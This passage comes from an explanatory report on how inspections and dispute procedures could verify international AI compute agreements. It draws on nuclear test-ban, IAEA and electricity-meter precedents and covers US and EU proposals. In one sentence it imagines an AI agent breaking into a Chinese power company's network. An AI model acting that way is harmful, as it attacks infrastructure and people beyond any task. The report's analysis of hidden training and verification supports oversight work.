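| 7 | 10% | 42% |

In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so their chances would have been better than this. Better seismology could also have replaced some inspections. If it had cut the number of unexplained tremors from 70 to 30, three inspections would have covered the same share of them as seven did before.

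The arithmetic does not show whether a 10 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a test, or whether four more visits are worth the extra spying. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five might not have saved the deal. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

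Inspection quotas did eventually work in the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011 and gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. In an AI agreement, better power monitoring could reduce unexplained alarms and so the number of inspections a party needs to request.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists.

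To evaluate a model, the office can require access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the act's other rules on these models.

These powers resemble the IAEA's special inspection, because inadequate information can lead to an evaluation. They differ in what the inspector gets to see, since the act's articles on evaluation do not mention entering a data centre, counting its chips or attaching a meter. An evaluation can show what a model does, but testing the finished model is unlikely to reveal that a provider left a training run out of its compute total. The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

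### What US officials could demand

In the United States, AI developers choose whether to give the federal government access to unreleased models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and rules out compulsory licensing. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

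That deadline comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also compares three of the four proposals in this table. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who would look | At what | If they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models, before internal or external use | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
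| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models, before release | The developer could not release the model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Models, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |

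The SAFE AI Act would come closest to continuous inspection. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. The draft would also let the government enforce limits on the growth of companies' model capabilities or on the inputs to development. Computing is one of the main inputs, so enforcing such a limit would require access to job logs and chip inventories as well as to models. Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

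Deadlines affect who bears the risk of a slow inspection. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could get 30 more. If the NSA did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. That protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it gives them a reason to answer questions slowly, unless the deadline is paused while the agency waits for a reply.

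The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to settle who pays the outside evaluators and who licenses them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises both questions. It also quotes Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, as doubting that outside testers can change a company's behaviour without other tools. North Korea's refusal of access in 1993 supports Bogen's point, because inspectors who can only ask for access depend on someone else to penalise a refusal.

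### How much access is "access"?

The written terms of access can be narrower than the access promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November the company named four outside organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

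One assessor, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem probably won't want the company told first. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

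This is a voluntary programme, so OpenAI was free to set its terms. A law that only required companies to "provide access" could leave them with much the same freedom. To prevent that, the law would need to list the systems, records and people that inspectors may reach, and specify who decides when a company claims that something is too sensitive.

### Inspection in a draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. It also provides for challenge inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for suspected undeclared sites.

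The low limit on clusters makes sense given the training ban, because at the speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But 16 chips fit in two servers and draw roughly 16 kW, too little for a grid company to notice. Challenge inspectors would therefore need the right to enter ordinary offices and university laboratories, and many searches would find nothing. MIRI's draft also restricts some AI research, and inspectors cannot verify compliance with that restriction by counting chips.

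War on the Rocks describes a possible, less demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and could continue them under monitoring. National laws would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection in which the host may protect specified secrets.

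| | MIRI's draft | *War on the Rocks*' example |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Declare large runs and allow monitoring |
| Routine monitoring | Every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents | Large clusters, cloud providers and covered laboratories |
| Inspection on suspicion | Challenge inspection | Managed access requested by a joint secretariat |

The second agreement requires less access because it is meant to prevent surprise rather than training. Both agreements need inspectors who can find undeclared chips, since a party that wanted to cheat would do so at a site it had not declared.

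Inspectors might also need to visit places other than data centres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add chip factories, where inspectors could check production, and AI developers, where they could interview staff, audit documents and possibly review code. The paper expects visits to data centres to reveal unauthorised training only if the chips keep some kind of activity log. A rack of servers looks the same whether its chips are training a model or answering questions.

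### What an inspection gives away

States often reject inspections because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses an adversary could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited activities share a building. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo has one use.

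An AI data centre is large, fixed and uses a lot of electricity, so it is easier to find than a fermenter. But the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a threshold might also learn how many chips a country can mobilise, how often they fail, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its training.

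An inspection could expose three kinds of secrets. The first is model weights, the parameters produced by training, which are worth stealing because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. The second is customers' prompts and files, which belong to people who never agreed to an inspection. The third is military use, which may be the most sensitive, and a government may refuse to confirm even that a site does military work.

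The managed-access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention would only partly suit data centres. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of searching them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way. Most of these measures would work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would hide the activity that inspectors had come to check.

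The test ban treaty's restricted areas would be even less suitable. A restricted area of four square kilometres is a small part of a 1,000 km² search for a bomb crater or radioactive gas, but it could hide almost any data centre. For military computing, the parties could instead exempt a fixed number of chips. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, so 2,000 exempt chips would take about four years to complete a run of that size. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had moved extra chips into the exempt building, for example by watching its entrances.

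### Can inspectors see less and still know enough?

One way to protect secrets is to keep the data on site. The IAEA's model text lets a state require inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, provided the information stays available for them to re-examine. The secure evaluation environment described earlier would do the same for AI models. This works well against theft, but the party under suspicion keeps the evidence. The agreement should therefore treat lost or altered records as a violation, and the verifier should hold hashes that would reveal any change.

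Keeping data on site also helps with a problem specific to AI, which is that a government storing harmless-looking records today may be able to extract much more from them in ten years with better AI models. War on the Rocks argues that the monitored side has to allow for both present and future inferences. The risk grows the longer an agreement requires inspectors to keep copies.

The parties can also limit the number of questions an inspector may ask, which protects large secrets better than small ones. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and the terabyte of weights in the example model contains 8 trillion bits. An inspector asking a thousand such questions a day would need about 22 million years to extract them. A customer's message of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so a strict limit would protect that too. But one badly chosen question could reveal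 whether a site does military work, because that is a single bit.

Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If a company reported every week whether a declared training run was in progress, a year of reports would show when each run began and ended, and roughly how quickly the company was producing new models. The parties would have to examine the whole series of questions before agreeing to any of them. They could also limit what the reports reveal by making them less frequent, but they would then notice violations later.

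Agreed equipment addresses a different fear, that an inspector's device secretly records more than it should. The INF procedure, which lets the host pick a set of equipment to take apart, works for a simple current probe but is harder to apply to a network tap, which handles the most sensitive data in the building. Baker and colleagues think taps could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips, and many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested. Even if a device records only what was agreed, the other side can still draw conclusions from its output.

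The last safeguard is to choose the inspectors carefully. In 1999 it emerged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government, so a host has good reason to care who the inspectors are. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject inspectors in advance, but not after they have received notice of an inspection. Without that limit, a host could delay a visit by objecting to one inspector after another. Screening protects each side from known spies, but it can't stop a vetted engineer from remembering an unusual cooling design.

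Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people instead of devices: staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology and reveal less about the equipment than devices do. Their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation. If 50 people work on a secret run and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. With ten people, the chance is 18 per cent. A state would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

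These safeguards cover different secrets, and none protects everything. A sensible inspection would leave weights and customer data on site, let inspectors ask a short list of approved questions, and exempt a counted set of military chips. Each side would still learn something about the other's computing capacity. War on the Rocks calls it a conjecture that monitoring advanced computing could keep evidence of compliance separate from other secrets when the adversary is a state. Governments would have to decide, much as they did in 1963, whether the warning they gained was worth the information they gave up.

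### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to inspect each other. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. VOA (2026) reported that the emergency mechanism was still not operational in mid-November.

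An incident channel relies on declarations. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack, but Beijing would have no agreed way to check. The channel could still prevent a panic, especially if both sides had already decided who answers the call and what information to share.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Verifying compliance would probably mean examining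 command systems, which both militaries would be especially reluctant to show each other.

Inspections seem unlikely to begin soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A bilateral agreement might avoid that objection, because the United States and China could inspect each other without giving an international agency authority over them, as Washington and Moscow did under the INF Treaty.

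## What happens when the two sides' accounts differ?

Governments that let inspectors in can still disagree about what the inspectors found. Electricity suppliers and their customers often have disputes over meter readings, and they have a routine way to settle them.

### A disputed electricity meter

In Britain, Schedule 7 to the Electricity Act 1989 sets the rules for disputes about electricity meters. Once a customer or supplier gives notice of a genuine dispute about a meter's accuracy, neither may remove or alter the meter without an official examiner's approval until they have settled the dispute or the examiner has tested the meter. Ordinary meters may read up to 2.5 per cent high or 3.5 per cent low. If a meter is outside those limits, the examiner's report must state how long it has or may have been wrong, and by how much.

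Suppose a small business's meter recorded 520 MWh over five months, and the examiner concludes that it read 4 per cent high throughout. The true figure is 500 MWh, so at £200 per MWh the supplier owes the customer £4,000. A meter reading 2 per cent high would have passed.

The act also sets the burden of proof. Unless either side proves otherwise, a court presumes that an approved, properly installed meter was accurate within the limits and that the examiner's conclusions about its accuracy on the day of the test are correct. A household can also take a disputed bill to an ombudsman.

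This works because the law set the permitted error before the argument began, and because the examiner can test the instrument in dispute. Governments arguing about secret nuclear tests have rarely had either advantage.

### Was the Soviet Union breaking the 150-kiloton limit?

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT.) Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but from 1976 both said they were observing it. For much of that time, the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

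The main source here for the history of the dispute is *The Politics of Verification* by van der Vink and Paine (1993). Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a complete test ban. They were therefore not neutral, but their technical account is easy to follow and check.

Both countries planned to monitor the limit with seismometers outside the other's borders. A seismometer records ground motion, from which analysts calculate a magnitude. They then find the yield from

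magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + bias correction.

The constants *A* and *B* came from explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. Without a correction, a formula with these constants overestimates the yield of Soviet tests.

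American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

As a remedy, the treaty's protocol required each side to disclose the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. Analysts could have used those tests to calibrate the formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and it did not take place until June 1988.

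Meanwhile, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a downward correction for bias, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test.

Suppose the uncorrected formula made explosions in Kazakhstan look 2.25 times too big. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, applying half the correction removes only a factor of 1.5, the square root of 2.25. A 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at 225 kilotons.

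The estimates also had a random error of about a factor of two, so without bias, 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and 2.5 per cent should fall above 300. The leftover bias in this example would raise the share above 300 to about 21 per cent.

A low correction is a reasonable way to choose which tests to ask about if missing a violation is worse than asking an unnecessary question, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. A few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons with the best estimate of the bias, though van der Vink and Paine report that all were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites.

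US officials treated uncertainty about the size of Soviet nuclear tests as evidence of violations. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and cited this as the reason for saying that violations were likely. Other officials argued that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That is possible, but a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have had only about a one-in-40 chance that it would be measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance that it would be measured at 600 or more.

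### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but for a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

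Seismic estimates could also be improved by combining methods. Using three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. According to van der Vink and Paine, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not measure yields significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements.

In August and September 1988 the two countries jointly tested their methods on one explosion at each side's test site. For the explosion at the American site, in Nevada, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismic stations gave 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty.

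It probably had, because a reading of 163 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with a yield from about 125 to 212 kilotons. But Washington had given Soviet tests much less benefit of the doubt.

The experiment helped end the dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. A new protocol let each side use either the cable method or seismic stations inside the testing country to measure the other's tests if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons. But the Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so nobody ever used the agreed measurements on a Soviet test.

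Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle was political, because better measurements could not satisfy officials who did not want the next treaty. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a planned explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. They say opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX partly for that reason, and cite a former Pentagon official who described the strategy similarly.

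### A small signal near Lop Nur

In the next dispute, the two sides disagreed about whether there had been an explosion at all. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* describes the details that another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw placed about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. He said there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion.

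China called the U.S. accusation that it had conducted a nuclear test "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced a return to testing the previous October (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

The organisation set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took neither side. On the day of the accusation, it said its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. When asked about the exact minute, the organisation then reported two events 12 seconds apart, both far below that level, and said the data alone could not establish their cause (CTBTO, 2026).

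NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, was also cautious. It found a small signal from the region. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground, were strong relative to its shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but earthquakes sometimes show it too, especially in data from only one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

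The size of the signal does not show which side is right. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that if the event was a nuclear test, its magnitude would suggest a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes. Yeaw said China had hidden the true size by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. According to a US National Academies report that Liang cites, decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock.

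*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German think tank SWP, multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to allow for a cavity, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes. SWP then argues that such a large yield points to a nuclear explosion. This is partly circular, because the yield is large only if there was a cavity, and the main reason to suspect a cavity is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test.

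SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. The locations CTBTO gives for the two events are about 60 km apart, which would rule this out if they were accurate. They may be wrong because the signals were so weak, so the second event provides little evidence for either side's account.

Knowing how common such signals are in the area would help. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed three days of the network's data, searching for signals that resembled those of past events, and found 30 events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day that suggest mining or other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic detections, and Kitov does not say what caused the signal at 9:18, but the results make an industrial explanation harder to dismiss.

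Other evidence has not helped much. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. PISM, a Polish research institute, points out that the cause could have been a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment with no nuclear chain reaction (2026). The United States may have secret intelligence, but Yeaw would not say whether it does.

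### Who could decide the Lop Nur case?

At present, nobody can settle a difference between the two sides' accounts. The test ban treaty has a procedure for doing so, but it cannot take effect until nine more states, including the United States and China, ratify the treaty.

If the treaty were in force, Washington could ask China for an explanation, either directly or through the treaty's executive council. China would have 48 hours to reply after receiving the request. Washington could also request an on-site inspection. The treaty, as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the council to consider any concern about compliance and consult the states involved. The council can ask a state to correct the situation by a deadline, or take the matter to the conference of all members.

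Most substantive decisions need 34 votes, two thirds of the council's 51 members. The conference tries for consensus first. If that fails, the president delays the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise, and then two thirds of those voting can decide. The conference can suspend a state's treaty rights, recommend collective measures or bring the case to the United Nations.

The organisation's technical staff must give every member equal access to all the data, raw and processed. The members judge what an event was, and the staff do not decide whether a state has broken the treaty. This protects the staff from pressure to take sides, but it means a well-supported accusation can still fail in a vote.

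A working procedure would have been most useful in 2020, when inspectors could have looked for argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion can leave behind. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so none would have been left by the time the United States made its accusation, almost 60 half-lives later.

The United States is trying to get better at detecting decoupled tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives and tracer materials in a Nevada tunnel, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The results will improve American models, but China has little reason to trust a calibration it did not observe. A joint experiment like the one in 1988 would be more useful in a dispute.

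### How the IAEA gets from an anomaly to a finding

When accounts differ, the IAEA has a body that can decide. IAEA inspectors call an unusual condition an "anomaly" if it might mean a state has diverted nuclear material, such as a broken seal or material they cannot account for. Kimpson compares an alarm from an AI power monitor to such an anomaly.

The inspectors first ask the state for an explanation, then check it against records, samples and further visits. If they cannot resolve the problem, the agency's director general reports to its board of 35 member states. The board can find that the state has not complied, call on it to correct the violation and report it to the UN Security Council.

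The board's decision on Iran took more than six years. In 2019 inspectors found particles of processed uranium at a site in Tehran that Iran had not declared as nuclear. In 2020 Iran kept them out of two other sites for months, and samples later taken there also contained uranium particles. The agency did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible. After several resolutions calling for cooperation, the board asked for a comprehensive report, which the director general delivered at the end of May 2025.

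On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The finding rested on Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, so the board did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. Iran said the decision was political and had no technical or legal basis.

The finding did not itself refer Iran to the Security Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The body that made the finding had clear authority and years of evidence, but its decision did not get inspectors better access.

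### Testing a procedure on 40 megawatts

An AI agreement could borrow from all these cases to handle a dispute like the one in the earlier example, where a site draws 100 MW but its declared chips account for only about 60 MW. The verifier suspects that the other 40 MW is powering 40,000 undeclared chips, and the operator blames inefficient cooling.

The parties first need the same data. In the Lop Nur case, outsiders could check the American claim within days because they had access to seismic recordings. An AI company would not want to publish second-by-second power readings, but both sides' experts could examine them on site.

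The two sides also need to agree on how to interpret the readings. The 150-kiloton dispute was about converting magnitude into yield, and converting power into operations is similarly difficult because the energy per operation varies so much. The parties could run a known job on the operator's own chips while both sides recorded the power. At the speed used earlier, a job of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would take 10,000 chips about seven hours. Such a test would reveal more about the site's cooling and overhead than tests elsewhere, although an operator could still use a different number format for hidden work.

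The next safeguard is to keep two sealed records, made by separate instruments. If each side's meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 MW, their readings should seldom differ by more than about 0.6 MW. A 2 MW difference would mean that at least one instrument was faulty or had been tampered with. The parties cannot tell from the two readings which meter is wrong, so they should also agree on a laboratory to test them. As with a British electricity meter, neither side should be able to touch either instrument until the test.

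A standing technical panel could then estimate the unexplained load. Each side might name two members, and those four would choose a fifth before any dispute arose. The panel should report its best estimate and the uncertainty, and let the political body decide how cautious to be. The US Air Force's panel combined the two steps when it recommended half a correction, so its caution became part of the measurement and was easy to mistake for evidence.

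Deadlines matter more for AI than for nuclear material, because a training run may finish before the inquiry does. This table shows how much computing 40,000 hidden chips could do after the alarm, during a fairly quick procedure.

| Day | Step | Operations completed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator preserves all logs and stored data | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | Operator explains the extra power | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
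| 10 | Inspectors visit | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 | Technical panel reports | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 45 | Political body decides | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

If the agreement banned training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a hidden run could pass that limit on the eighth day, before the inspectors arrived. The verifier would therefore need the authority to order a temporary cap on the site's power use, such as 60 MW from the third day. The IAEA's model agreement similarly lets the board demand urgent action without waiting for a dispute to be settled.

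A temporary limit could be expensive for an innocent operator. If the 40 MW was powering chips doing permitted work that the operator had forgotten to declare, idling them would cost about $81 million by day 45, at $2 per chip per hour. If the power was going to cooling, the site might have to switch off declared chips to stay under 60 MW. The operator could instead let inspectors watch the disputed equipment while it kept running. The parties could also agree that the verifier would compensate the operator for a mistaken order, which would discourage weak accusations.

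### Who has to prove what?

If the verifier had the whole burden of proof, violations would be easy to hide, since the operator holds most of the evidence. But if the burden fell entirely on the operator, it might have to prove something it can't. China, for instance, could not easily prove now that nothing exploded at Lop Nur in 2020.

A fairer rule would shift the burden of proof in steps. The verifier would have to show that the reading differed from the declaration by more than the agreed uncertainty. The operator would then have to explain the difference, using only records the agreement already required it to keep. In the example, the verifier investigates any unexplained load above about 10 MW. If cooling records accounted for 32 of the 40 MW, the remaining 8 MW would be below that threshold and the case would close. The operator might still have 8,000 hidden chips, so the verifier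 should not treat a closed case as proof of compliance.

Missing records need separate treatment. An honest operator can lose a day of data, so for a short gap the parties could use substitute values or repeat the work. If destroying records or refusing access is itself a violation, the verifier does not have to prove what the operator was hiding. Similarly, the IAEA's board could act on Iran's lack of cooperation.

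The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be at least as severe as the penalty for the violation it might conceal. If the fine were $100 million for illegal training and $20 million for refusing inspectors, a guilty operator would refuse. An operator with military secrets might have a legitimate reason to refuse, so it should be able to offer other evidence first.

Consequences can also increase in stages. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly. An AI agreement could similarly waive the penalty for a small overrun if the developer reports it promptly. It should limit how often a developer can use this allowance, or developers will plan to use it every time. Larger or repeated breaches could lead to closer monitoring, then a temporary shutdown and finally penalties.

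### What the AI proposals leave open

Most AI proposals describe parts of this process, but few cover all of it.

| Proposal | What it provides | What the parties would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A series of responses, from a request for clarification to a shutdown and penalties | Voting rules, deadlines and appeals |
| Kimpson | An alarm that leads to an investigation, and ways to test the monitor | How the investigation works and who decides |
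| Dean and Larsen | An outside auditor, publication of unresolved discrepancies, and legal penalties for false statements | Who rules on the discrepancies |
| War on the Rocks' example | A joint US–Chinese secretariat that compares reports and requests access | What happens if its two halves disagree |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites | How much unexplained power or computing is enough for a finding |
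| EU AI Act | Investigation and fines by the European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | An independent way to measure training compute |

The EU has the clearest authority, since its court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but the EU would have to rely heavily on the developer's own count of operations. The technical proposals offer independent measurements but include much less detail about who may act on them.

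An agreement between only two countries also needs a way to break a tie. For some disputes, the IAEA's model agreement has each side name an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If the two arbitrators cannot agree on a third within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Arbitration is not available for a finding by the IAEA's board that it cannot verify a state's compliance.

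The United States and China might let an outside arbitrator settle a narrow factual question, such as whether a site drew more than 10 MW above what its declared work could explain. They would be much less likely to let one decide whether either country had broken the treaty. A ruling on the power draw would still be useful, because the accused side could no longer attribute the excess to a faulty meter.
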